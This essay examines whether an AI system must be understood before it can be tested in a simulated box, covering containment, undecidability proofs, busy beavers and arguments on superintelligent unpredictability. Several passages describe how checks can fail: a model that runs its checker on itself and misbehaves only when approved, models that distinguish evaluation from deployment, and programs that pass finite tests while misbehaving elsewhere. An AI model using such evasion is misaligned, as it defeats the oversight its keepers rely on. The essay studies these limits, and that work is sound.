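# Whether a Superintelligence Must Be Understood Before It Can Be Tested in Simulation

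## What it means to simulate an AI system, and the argument in outline

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system far more capable than the best human minds in nearly every field. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those fields, and left open how anyone would build one. Researchers who worry about such a system want to learn what it will do before it can do damage. One proposal is to let it act in a simulated environment, watch it, and release it only if it behaves well. A well-known objection is that this cannot work because nobody can simulate a system they don't understand.

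Testing of this kind is one use of containment, or boxing, which means keeping an AI system in an environment where it can affect the outside world only through channels its keepers allow. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) discussed containers for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human ability in every area. They wanted containers to let researchers safely test systems "they do not fully understand", so they saw a lack of understanding as a reason for containment. They did not think testing could replace good design, and they warned that tests of whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) likewise treats containment as a tool for testing and development, not a long-term solution. Containment comes before deployment, when a system is used in the real world.

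Developers can already test weaker systems in a similar way. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods for AI agents (systems that act through tools such as email or a database), recommends trying an agent in isolation before granting it real tools. Testers build mock websites, company documents and emails, and plant secrets and malicious instructions in them. They can also use a language model to simulate outside services. If the agent decides to delete records or transfer money, no real records or money are affected, and the testers can trace which intermediate step led to the decision.

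### Three things people call simulating an AI

In a test like that, the agent is real and only its world is simulated. But people also speak of simulating the AI itself, by which they may mean forecasting its behaviour or analysing its code. Much of the objection's plausibility comes from confusing these different meanings.

A small program shows the difference. It takes a whole number, halves it if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. It repeats this step until it reaches 1, then deletes every file on the machine. Before running the program on a machine that matters, a cautious owner would want to know whether it will delete the files.

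The owner can run an exact copy in a simulated world. An exact copy is the system's own program and stored numbers, run again, not a description of them. A simulated world is an artificial environment where the system runs without affecting anything real; here, a spare machine full of worthless files will do. When the copy starts at 27, its number climbs as high as 9,232 and reaches 1 after 111 steps, and the program deletes the worthless files. The owner has learned what happens with 27 without using any mathematics. Since nothing in the program depends on chance, the same input would have the same result on the real machine. Making an AI system repeatable in this way takes some arranging, so Babcock and colleagues ask that a container make every run repeatable, with all randomness coming from an explicit starting value.

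A predictive model is a separate, usually simpler, representation of a system, built to forecast what the system will do. This program has a decent one. Tripling an odd number and adding one always gives an even number, and on average two halvings follow before the next odd number. Each odd number in a run should therefore be about three quarters the size of the one before, so runs should shrink. With one tripling and two halvings per cycle, a run starting at n should take about 3 × ln(n) / ln(4/3) steps, which gives 34 steps for 27. The model predicts the outcome correctly, but the real run is more than three times as long. Runs from the neighbouring numbers, 26 and 28, take only 10 and 18 steps, although the formula gives nearly the same figure for both. Building this model took some understanding of the rule, but the owner could have built one with hardly any by timing a few thousand runs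 and fitting a curve.

A decision procedure is an algorithm that always finishes and gives a correct yes or no for every case of a question. Here the question is whether the program, started at a given number, deletes the files. Running the program does not settle this in every case. If some number kept climbing and never came down to 1, the owner of the spare machine could not tell whether to wait longer. Computers have checked every starting number up to about 2.36 × 10²¹, and all of them reach 1, but nobody has proved the Collatz conjecture, which says that every number does. If the conjecture is true, a trivial decision procedure exists that always answers yes, but the owner has no assurance that it is correct. John Conway proved in 1972 that no decision procedure can exist for a wider family of similar rules. A question with no decision procedure is called undecidable.

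A person can run the copy without understanding the program or even remembering any school arithmetic. Someone who understands all of the program's few lines still cannot say whether every starting number ends in deletion. Current AI systems are much larger, but they too consist of a program and a store of numbers produced by training. Their owners can copy the program and the numbers without being able to explain either.

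### The news story and the paper

The popular wording of the objection comes from a January 2021 ScienceAlert story by David Nield about a new paper on controlling superintelligence. Nield wrote that controlling a system far beyond human comprehension would require a simulation of it that people could study, and that if people cannot comprehend the system, "it's impossible to create such a simulation". *Researchers* (2021), on the news site Mind Matters, quoted the passage and credited it to Nield but introduced it as part of the paper's "media release", which made it look like the scientists' own summary. ScienceAlert has since rerun the story in updated versions with the same reasoning.

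According to the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, the researchers imagined an algorithm that first simulates the AI's behaviour and halts the AI if that behaviour turns out to be harmful, and they concluded that nobody can build one. The Next Web's *Containment algorithms won’t stop super-intelligent AI, scientists warn* (2021) described the same design. The release does not argue that simulating an AI requires understanding it. It does quote Manuel Cebrian, one of the researchers, as saying that some machines already perform important tasks "without programmers fully understanding how they learned it", which may explain the news story's emphasis on understanding. But Cebrian was talking about losing control of such machines, and his remark fits poorly with the idea that running a system requires understanding it, since these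 machines already run without being fully understood.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that strict containment requires simulation, and that such simulation is "theoretically (and practically) impossible". (Their 2016 version of the paper had "infeasible" instead of "impossible".) To support this, they assume that a superintelligence could run any program a computer can run, on input as complex as the state of the world, and they prove that no general procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the result will harm people. Understanding the code perfectly would not remove that limit.

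Alfonseca and colleagues describe the objectives a superintelligence might pursue as "incomprehensible", but incomprehensibility plays no part in their proof. They also assume that one machine can rerun another, and their definitions include the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can reproduce the behaviour of any program on any input. In the terms used for the small program above, they rule out a decision procedure, and they use exact copies themselves.

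Alfonseca and colleagues also define containment more narrowly than ordinary usage does. They call a machine containable only if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm *and allows it to act otherwise*. Sealing the machine permanently in a box with no way out would ordinarily count as containment, but it fails this definition. They regard permanent isolation as giving up the benefits for which anyone would build the system, so they suppose a perfect box in which human experts test the system to decide whether to let it out. Their argument therefore needs prediction, because the experts have to sort harmful actions from harmless ones in advance.

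### The argument in five steps

Nield's reasoning is worth examining, even though it isn't in the paper, because other people hold similar views on independent grounds. The argument from comprehension, with its unstated steps filled in, is as follows.

1. The system may act in the real world only if its keepers know beforehand that it is safe.
2. To know this without exposing anyone to the system, the keepers need a simulation.
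3. A simulation requires a model of the system.
4. A model requires an understanding of the system.
5. The designers of a superintelligence lack that understanding.

It follows that the keepers can never let the system act, and containment by simulation fails. The steps lead to that conclusion if "simulation" and "model" each keep one meaning throughout, but step 3 means different things depending on the sense of "simulate".

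If the simulation is an exact copy running in a simulated world, the copy is the only "model" anyone needs. Step 4 is then false, because the owner of the file-deleting program made a copy without understanding it. If "model" instead means a simplified representation, step 4 seems more plausible, but step 3 is false, because a copy can run without one.

Suppose instead that the simulation is a forecast. Step 3 is then true by definition, because a forecast of this kind is the output of a predictive model. The argument then depends on step 4, which is not obviously true. The curve fitted to a few thousand timed runs is also a predictive model, and it rests more on observation than on understanding. It is harder to say whether a model like that could work for a system much cleverer than its observers, and this is where the argument is strongest.

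If the simulation is a decision procedure, steps 3 to 5 hardly matter, because a decision procedure works on the code itself, and the keepers may have a perfect copy of it. Where no such procedure exists, the reason is a mathematical limit that would apply even to a designer who understood everything.

A defender can repair the argument by reading "simulation" as "predictive model" from the start. Step 2 then makes the much stronger claim that only a forecasting model will give the keepers the knowledge they need. This claim has some support, because watching a copy shows what the system did in one artificial world with the inputs it met there, while step 1 requires knowledge of what it will do outside. The run from 27 gave the owner no information about 28. The repaired argument seems better than the original, but it is about how well tests predict behavior in use. Understanding now matters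 because it helps the keepers make that prediction from test results, but they don't need it to run the test.

The main views in the debate part company at different steps:

- An article in Scientific American, relying on a 2022 paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, holds that people can neither understand how AI works nor predict what it will do. That is to accept steps 4 and 5, and the article concludes that current efforts will not make human-level AI safe.
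- Alfonseca and colleagues accept steps 1 and 2 and then reach their conclusion by a theorem, without using steps 3 to 5.
- Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, in CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), reject step 5 as a fixed fact. Engineers can write a particular program so that people can follow and check it, they argue, even though no procedure works for arbitrary programs. They grant that complex systems may still be hard to predict in practice.
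- The philosopher David Chalmers's proposal to confine AI systems to virtual worlds implies rejecting step 3, at least where "model" means more than a copy.
- People who would settle for a small risk reject step 1, which demands knowledge. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that billions of programs run every day without a formal guarantee of safety, though they doubt that the same practical confidence carries over to a superintelligence.

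Another group of doubts concerns whether simulation would be enough, which the five steps do not address. Step 2 makes simulation necessary, but evidence from present systems suggests that it is not sufficient. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 found that some models can distinguish evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour in response, according to its press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The report also notes that evaluations before deployment do not always predict real-world behaviour, according to the summary in CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* (2026). Someone persuaded by these findings can agree that simulated tests fall short of the knowledge step 1 demands and still think that steps 3 to 5 give the wrong reason.

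## The proof that no general procedure can tell whether a program will do harm

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that testing a superintelligence, even in a perfect box, could not prove it safe. Their argument rests on a result that Alan Turing proved in 1936 in computability theory, the study of which questions an algorithm can answer. It does not depend on whether anyone understands the superintelligence.

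### Turing machines and the halting problem

Turing described an idealised computer simple enough to prove theorems about. A Turing machine has an endless tape of cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step it looks up its state and the symbol under the head in a fixed table, which gives it a symbol to write, a direction to move and a new state. It halts if the table has no instruction for that state and symbol.

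Computer scientists generally accept the Church–Turing thesis that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation that an algorithm can. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that, under current physics, the same limit applies to every physical device. A superintelligence might calculate much faster than existing computers, but it could not compute anything that a Turing machine cannot.

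The halting problem is to tell whether a given machine T, started on a given input I, will ever halt. If T halts, running it will eventually show this. But if T is still running after a billion steps, it may halt on the next one or never. Turing proved that no algorithm gives the right answer for every machine and input.

To see why, suppose such an algorithm, Halt(T, I), existed. A programmer could then write a short program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses Halt to check whether that program halts when given its own text as input. If Halt returns yes, Contrary loops forever, and if Halt returns no, Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what Halt predicts. Halt is wrong either way, so no such algorithm can exist.

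### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues represent a superintelligence as a program R that receives an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to its output, R(D). They grant for the sake of argument that somebody has already written a precise definition of harm in a programming language, which is generous. They then split containment into two functions:

- Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans, and FALSE otherwise.
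- Control(R, D) calls Harm, disables R(D) if the answer is TRUE, and allows it if the answer is FALSE.

The proof is about Harm because Control depends entirely on it. Alfonseca and colleagues reason that Harm has to simulate R(D) in isolation, because the check itself must not hurt anyone. That doesn't quite follow, since a checker might analyse the code without running it. The error doesn't affect the proof, which covers every kind of checker.

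The proof uses a third program, HaltHarm(T, I), which has two lines:

1. Execute T(I).
2. Execute HarmHumans().

The first line of HaltHarm runs a Turing machine T on an input I. This cannot hurt anyone, because a Turing machine only changes symbols on its own tape. The second line calls a routine that harms people in a finite time. The computer reaches the second line only if the first one finishes, so HaltHarm harms people if and only if T halts on I. The file-deleting program in the previous section has the same structure. Its first part repeats the halving and tripling until it reaches 1, and its second part deletes the files.

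Suppose that Harm exists. We could then find out whether T halts on I by computing Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)). The result would be TRUE if T halts and FALSE if it runs forever. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm cannot exist. The harming problem is thus undecidable, which is Theorem 1 of the paper.

The proof is correct, and neither a faster computer nor a cleverer checker would change its conclusion. But it rules out only a version of Harm that always finishes, never misses a harmful case and never raises a false alarm, for every program and every input. The theorem does not cover a checker that may answer "don't know". Given the precise definition of harm that Alfonseca and colleagues allow, the keepers could run R on D in isolation for an hour and approve it only if it finishes in that time without doing harm. This checker blocks many harmless programs,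 including HaltHarm whenever T runs forever, but it never approves a harmful one.

### From all programs to one superintelligence

Theorem 1 is about all programs, but the keepers of a superintelligence have only one. Alfonseca and colleagues connect the two cases with Assumption 2. They put no limit on the complexity of the program or its input, and infer that R can do whatever a universal Turing machine does and that D contains every possible input to such a machine. They add that the language of R contains at least one operation, HarmHumans, that harms people in a finite time. They conclude in Corollary 3 that the containment problem is incomputable, meaning that no single algorithm can solve every instance of it.

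In February 2021, a month after the paper came out, researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk objected that the proof concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers deal with particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Likewise, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

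This is correct, but HaltHarm is itself a particular program, and its two lines stay the same for every input. Whether one fixed program will do harm can therefore be undecidable across its inputs, and Alfonseca and colleagues need only maintain that a superintelligence would be a program of this sort. The Cambridge researchers' second reply, that engineers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, is better. They also point out that a person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any program, and hardly anyone would call people unpredictable in principle for that reason.

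Alfonseca and colleagues had defended their assumption in the paper. The superintelligent machines they have in mind are written in Turing-complete languages (languages that can express any algorithm), have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as their input. They think machines need these features to help with problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change. Current practice partly supports them, since AI agents now routinely write and run code that no person has seen. But programs written in a Turing-complete language can still be predictable, including the "I am not dangerous" program.

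Corollary 3 applies to a system only if its harmful actions depend on how arbitrary computations turn out, as they do in HaltHarm by construction. The ability to run any program does not guarantee this. Consider a system that accepts any program, runs it in a sealed part of memory, discards the result, and prints "done" if the program finishes. This system can do everything a universal Turing machine can, and its language may well contain HarmHumans. Nobody has a general method for predicting whether it will print "done". Yet it is harmless as long as the seal holds, because the computation affects the world only through that message. A superintelligence's harmful actions might depend on arbitrary computations in the way Corollary 3 requires, but Assumption 2 does not establish that they do.

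Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) make the same leap in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*. They infer from the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably, so perfect alignment with human values is unattainable. They suggest letting many agents with different aims restrain one another. But the system that prints "done" is as expressive as a computer can be, and it is unpredictable in one respect and entirely safe in another. Unpredictability alone therefore does not make misalignment inevitable.

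Alfonseca and colleagues also make a concession that their paper's title omits. After Corollary 3, they compare containment to checking source code, another incomputable problem on which people have made progress by accepting approximate solutions. In the best case, they write, the keepers must accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. This passage, which is not in their 2016 version, greatly weakens the claim "cannot be contained", because it means that computability does not rule out containment that fails as rarely as anyone likes. The errors also need not include missed harm, since the one-hour checker's mistakes are all false alarms.

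However, a low average error rate over many programs gives little assurance if one of those programs is looking for the checker's mistakes. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that contains a copy of the checker, runs it on its own code, and misbehaves only if the verdict is favourable. Such a model defeats any checker that is claimed to be right about every program. It does not defeat the one-hour checker, because a program that first had to reproduce an hour of checking would run out of time and fail. A cautious checker can therefore be safe against a clever opponent, but its caution may leave the keepers with very little they can use.

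### Which properties Rice's theorem covers

Rice's theorem generalises Turing's result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it, and no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has such a property. Examples include whether a program ever accepts any input and whether two programs always give the same results. Alfonseca and colleagues apply the theorem to the property of displaying superintelligence and conclude that people may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived.

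Fox disputes that application. Fox calls a set of machines a trait, and calls the trait *semantic* if any two machines that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. Any other trait is *syntactic*. Sorting a list correctly is a semantic trait because it depends only on the input and output. Sorting it within a second is syntactic, because a slow program and a fast one can produce the same sorted list. Having exactly ten states is also syntactic, and can be decided by counting them. Fox proves that every non-trivial semantic trait is undecidable, which is Rice's theorem restated for machines. The theorem doesn't cover syntactic traits, some of which are decidable and some of which are not.

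Fox conjectures that a program must work within a time limit to count as intelligent. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people would have thought it less intelligent, however good the answers. Fox proves that any non-trivial trait with such a limit is syntactic. If the conjecture is right, Rice's theorem cannot be used to show that intelligence is undecidable, and Alfonseca and colleagues were wrong to use it this way.

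Fox's disagreement about containment is narrower. Fox accepts that containment is semantic, and therefore undecidable, under Alfonseca and colleagues' definition, in which only a machine's output can do harm. But Fox prefers a stricter definition, in which a contained machine must also not leak dangerous information while it works. A machine might write a secret on its tape and erase it before finishing, and an observer could read it in the meantime. Two machines with identical outputs can differ in this respect, so containment in the stricter sense is syntactic. Fox concludes that its decidability remains open, but expects it to be undecidable.

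This does not affect Theorem 1, which Alfonseca and colleagues prove directly from the halting problem, without Rice's theorem. Their method also seems to work on Fox's definition. Suppose a machine runs T on I and then writes a secret on its tape. If running T reveals nothing by itself, the machine leaks the secret exactly when T halts. Fox has shown that Rice's theorem does not apply to some questions, but not that those questions have a decision procedure.

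Fox ends with a more practical point from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that nobody has to work out how to control an arbitrary intelligent machine, because people choose what goes into the machines they build. Fox adds that this choice may help less than it seems to, since the makers of today's most advanced systems understand them poorly.

### Finite computers and programs that rewrite themselves

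Turing machines have endless tapes, while real computers have finite memory. A June 2026 preprint, Gumbau Mezquita's *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that the undecidability returns in another form when memory is finite.

The argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. First-order logic is the standard formal language for statements about objects and their relations. For any Turing machine M, the proof constructs a sentence describing a complete run of M as a finite grid, with time along one side and the tape along the other. The grid must start correctly, follow M's rules at each step and end in a halt. Such a grid exists if and only if M halts, so an algorithm that could tell which sentences are true in every finite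 structure would solve the halting problem.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a computer can decide whether a safety property holds in one fixed finite structure by searching it exhaustively, but that the question is undecidable when it covers all possible finite hardware configurations. Even for a fixed structure, the check can be impractical. For sufficiently rich safety specifications, it is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time.

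Trakhtenbrot's theorem does not rule out checking one system on one computer, because that case is fixed, although the search may take too much computation. Gumbau Mezquita replies that a general AI would not stay fixed, because it would rewrite itself. The preprint represents self-modification as a computable rule that turns each program into its successor, and proves that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the successor will have the same safety status as the original.

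That theorem has conditions:

- The successor's behaviour may depend only on what the earlier program computed, and not on how its code was written. This is hard to square with a system that edits its own source.
- The rule must turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one.
- A program that never produces any output must count as unsafe, and so must its successor. This is odd, since such a program would normally count as harmless. The condition is easy to relax, however, because Rice's theorem gives the same result whenever the rule preserves the safety status of some behaviours and not of others.

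Gumbau Mezquita then infers that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate. A small example shows this is wrong. Suppose the rule adds 1 to every answer a program gives, and a program is safe if it always answers and never answers 13. A program that always answers 12 is safe but its successor is not, so the theorem applies, and no algorithm can tell for every program whether the next version will keep its status. But a program that always answers 14 has successors that answer 15, 16, 17 and so on. Their behaviour never stops changing, and clearly none will ever answer 13. The theorem rules out a method that works for every starting program, but it still allows a proof for this one.

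Another result in the preprint is closer to what testers do and doesn't depend on undecidability. It concerns any checker that looks only at a program's answers to a finite set of questions and passes the program if they are all right. For any such checker, Gumbau Mezquita constructs a sequence of programs that pass every check and give wrong answers everywhere else. A perfect test record is therefore logically compatible with any amount of misbehaviour outside the test. The construction requires knowing the questions in advance, so it doesn't show that real systems will behave this way.

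### Limits on time and on input

A limit on running time makes the question of harm decidable. A limit on the inputs also does, but only if the system is known to finish on each of them, because even for a single input, such as a blank tape, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it halts. In both cases, deciding the question often takes far too much computation to be practical.

If the keepers ask only whether a program will do harm within T steps on a given input, they can find out by running an exact copy in isolation for T steps. A run of 100 steps proves that the file-deleting program started at 27 does no harm in that time. But the program deletes the files within 200 steps, so it would be dangerous to treat it as safe because of the shorter run. This test is harder to apply to a system at work in the world, because the system's inputs depend partly on its own earlier actions,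 and the keepers do not have those inputs in advance.

There is also no general shortcut for deciding whether a program will do harm within T steps. Imagine a checker that is right about every program and always needs fewer than a tenth of T steps. A programmer could write a program that runs this checker on its own text, does harm if the answer is "no harm within T steps", and stops without doing harm if the answer is "harm". The program would finish well before T, and the checker would be wrong about it in either case. The exact saving this argument rules out depends on how much extra time a computer needs to run one program inside another, and the time hierarchy theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, makes it precise. So a method that works for all programs needs roughly as many steps as the program it checks. Clearing a superintelligence for a year of work this way would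 take about a year's worth of the same computation. Particular programs can still allow enormous shortcuts. If a program's first instruction is to count to a trillion, a reader can tell what it will be doing for a long time without running it.

Developers already impose time limits of this kind. A language model uses a fixed amount of computation to produce each token (a word or part of a word). *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the paper by Melo and colleagues, points out that an agent that calls such a model in a loop is not guaranteed to stop, even though each call does. Adding a counter that ends the loop after a set number of steps guarantees that the agent stops.

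Limiting the input also makes the question decidable. Melo and colleagues observe that if a network accepts inputs of exactly L bits and always finishes, a computer can try all 2^L possible inputs and judge each output, without any insight into the network. But a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an input of 1,000 tokens, about a page or two of text, has 100,000^1,000, or 10^5000, possible inputs. A computer that had tried a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10^35 by now, so this method can't settle the question in practice.

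Melo and colleagues prefer to check each output before release, and they also favour building systems from parts with proven properties. In the output check, a judging program replaces any output it rejects with a harmless default. If the model always finishes, this guarantees that every released output satisfies the judge, and nobody has to predict what the model will do on other inputs. They identify the judge as the filter's weak point. Somebody has to write a program that recognises a harmful output, and when the output is a plan or a piece of software, that may require knowing what would happen if people used it. Alfonseca and colleagues did not address this problem because they took the definition of harm for granted.

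### Busy beavers, and deciding programs one at a time

Alfonseca and colleagues use the busy beaver, a puzzle that the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, to illustrate how hard the problem would be in practice. Among all Turing machines with n states that start on a blank tape and eventually halt, the busy beaver is the one that leaves the most non-blank symbols. No algorithm can identify busy beavers for every n. The 2016 version of their paper reported that people knew the answer only for machines with fewer than five states, and that about 40 five-state machines remained unsettled. They reasoned that if people could not solve the problem for machines this small, a superintelligence with an arbitrarily large number of states must be harder still.

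Volunteers have since settled the five-state case with a proof completed in 2024 and presented in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025). A five-state machine that halts takes at most 47,176,870 steps and leaves at most 4,098 non-blank symbols. A machine found in 1989 reaches both limits. To show that no other machine does better, the volunteers had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts.

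Turing had proved that no single method can tell whether every machine halts, so the researchers wrote many partial methods, called deciders, each of which works for some family of machines. Most deciders look for a set of tape configurations that includes the starting one, that the machine's rules never lead out of, and that contains no configuration where the machine halts. If such a set exists, the machine runs forever. Thirteen machines could not be settled by any decider and needed individual proofs. One of them runs for more than 10^51 seemingly chaotic steps before it settles into a repeating pattern, so nobody could have discovered the pattern by watching it step by step. Another keeps two counters that count in Fibonacci numbers, and it would halt only if they fell out of sync, which they never do. Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the whole argument.

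The example that Alfonseca and colleagues chose to show the problem's difficulty therefore now shows how people get past it. They noted that undecidability does not prevent an answer for any given n, and that the methods must become more complex without limit as n grows. Their comparison with superintelligence is weaker, because the number of states is a poor guide to difficulty. A program with a billion states may only look up answers in a long list. But a 25-state machine halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is false. Deciding whether that machine halts would settle a question that has been open since 1742.

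Blanchard and colleagues described it as an open question whether some machines with only six states halt. One of these, Antihydra, amounts to starting with 8 and repeatedly multiplying by 1.5, rounding down each time. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. Antihydra halts if, at any point, the sequence so far contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Under a simple statistical model, the chance of this is less than one in 10^224,394,394. Blanchard and colleagues warn that such models can be badly wrong, and that some have predicted with certainty that a machine would halt when it provably never does. Most people would still bet that Antihydra never halts, and Alfonseca and colleagues' error rate allows for forecasts of this kind.

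### Why the theorem does not depend on comprehension

Antihydra's rules are simple enough for a child to follow, but following them does not tell anyone whether it halts. HaltHarm is even simpler, with two lines that are easy to understand. Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem would hold even if people understood every line of every program. It would also hold if the checker were a superintelligence and schoolchildren wrote all the programs, because the proof does not depend on their relative intelligence.

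So the theorem does not support step 3 of the argument from comprehension, that a simulation requires a model, or step 4, that a model requires understanding. If anything, the busy beaver work suggests that understanding matters at a later stage. The collaborators could run all of their machines without knowing how any of them worked, but when a machine kept running, they needed insight to know what it would do after they stopped watching.

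## The view that a superintelligence cannot be modelled by people who do not understand it

The strongest form of the argument from comprehension is that people cannot build a good enough predictive model of something that thinks much better than they do. This would be a problem even if every question about the system were decidable. The researchers who settled the five-state busy beaver did not face it, because they were far cleverer than the machines they studied.

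### Vinge's principle

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, encountered this difficulty when he tried to write a story about amplified human intelligence. In a passage that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes in *Vingean uncertainty*, Vinge recalls that the editor John Campbell told him he could not write this story, and added, "Neither can anyone else." Vinge later made the point more broadly in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), where he called the arrival of superhuman intelligence a point at which "our models must be discarded".

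*Vinge's Principle*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site that Yudkowsky wrote for, extends this to any two agents of unequal ability. When a task is too complicated for perfect play, the less intelligent agent cannot predict the other's exact moves. The example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. Hardly anyone plays that well, so hardly anyone can predict all its moves, and its programmers can't either.

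The principle has limits. In tic-tac-toe, anyone who knows the basic strategy already plays perfectly, so no opponent can be unpredictably good. Arbital also restricts the claim to people working "without machine aid". A reader objects in a comment under the entry that a person could carry out Deep Blue's calculations on paper and find its exact move. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so at one position a minute, a person would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its search. The person would also be running an exact copy of Deep Blue rather than modelling it.

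Extra time might not help people model a superintelligence. Vinge distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a human-like mind running faster, from a "strong" kind that differs in quality. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. More people might not help either. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical match in which all the world's grandmasters together choose one move a day against AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. The essay predicts with great confidence that AlphaZero would win 100 games before the humans won one, though nobody has tried it.

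Chess also leaves out part of the difficulty, because both players can see every legal move. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) considers agents whose options people cannot list, especially agents that rely on facts people do not know. He imagines someone in the eleventh century who wants a cooler house. That person would understand bringing in cold river water, but would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because doing so takes physics that nobody then knew.

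### Yampolskiy's proof and the prediction paradox

Roman Yampolskiy, whose 2022 paper Scientific American relied on, had earlier put Vinge's principle in the form of a proof in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, he argues, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can make such predictions.

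This argument holds only for people without tools, because someone who relays a chess engine's moves from a phone makes the same decisions as the engine without being any good at chess. It also treats intelligence as a single quantity. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes positions that people judge better than Stockfish, an engine that can easily beat any human player. In one, Stockfish relied on an advantage in pieces that led only to a draw, so a person who saw this could predict a stronger player's mistake.

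The most serious gap is that the proof shows only that some decisions will be unpredictable. People might still be able to predict that none of those decisions will do harm. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance, and he concludes that unpredictability rules out "100% safe AI" but not safer AI.

He also argues from the number of states a mind can have, and he repeats this argument in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). A human mind has a finite number of states and some possible minds have many more, so he concludes that people could never fully understand those minds. But a thing can have more states than a brain and still be understood. An odometer with a billion billion wheels would have more states than a brain on any usual estimate, and anyone who has watched a car's odometer understands how it would work.

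On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), Yampolskiy compared controlling a superintelligence to building "a perpetual safety machine" that never slips, and he called for a permanent ban. Yudkowsky is more careful with the word "impossible". In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yudkowsky separates mathematical proofs of impossibility from "I can't see any way to do that", and says he has only ever meant the latter. So far, the claim that nobody can model a superintelligence well enough to be safe rests on people not seeing a way to do it rather than on a proof.

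Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum look for a stronger argument in another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. They hold that prediction is a more basic problem than giving an AI system the right values, because knowing whether its values are right requires knowing what it will tend to bring about. They also suspect a paradox, because intelligence is closely tied to predicting well. If a much less intelligent system could easily predict an AI system, the AI system would not be very intelligent.

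Their more careful version is about self-prediction. Deliberating means weighing reasons, and they think no intelligent system can be certain of the result before it has weighed them. Suppose a fairly simple algorithm could predict with certainty whether the system would choose to do harm. A sufficiently intelligent system could run the algorithm on itself and learn the result of its deliberation in advance. They take that to be impossible, so they conclude that no such algorithm exists.

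The weak point is the premise that a system can never be certain of such a result. A chess program that picks from a list of legal moves will never make an illegal one, however long it runs, and it could contain a proof of this without paradox. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could reply that a general AI system can consider harming people, while the chess program cannot consider an illegal move. That seems fair, but it limits their argument to systems that can consider harming people. They also concede that the argument does not apply to forecasts that are only probable. People often predict with some confidence what they will decide, for example that they won't have ice cream for dinner.

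### Predicting who wins

A weak player who cannot predict a chess engine's moves can still predict the result of the game. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal reports having a rating of about 1100 on the international scale, compared with 2853 for Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, and an estimated 3549 for the engine Stockfish 14. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated D points below an opponent should score about 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. For titotal against Stockfish, D is 2,449, so titotal should score about one point in 1.3 million games. Even if titotal could guess each of the engine's moves half the time, the chance of guessing them all in a 40-move game would be about one in a trillion.

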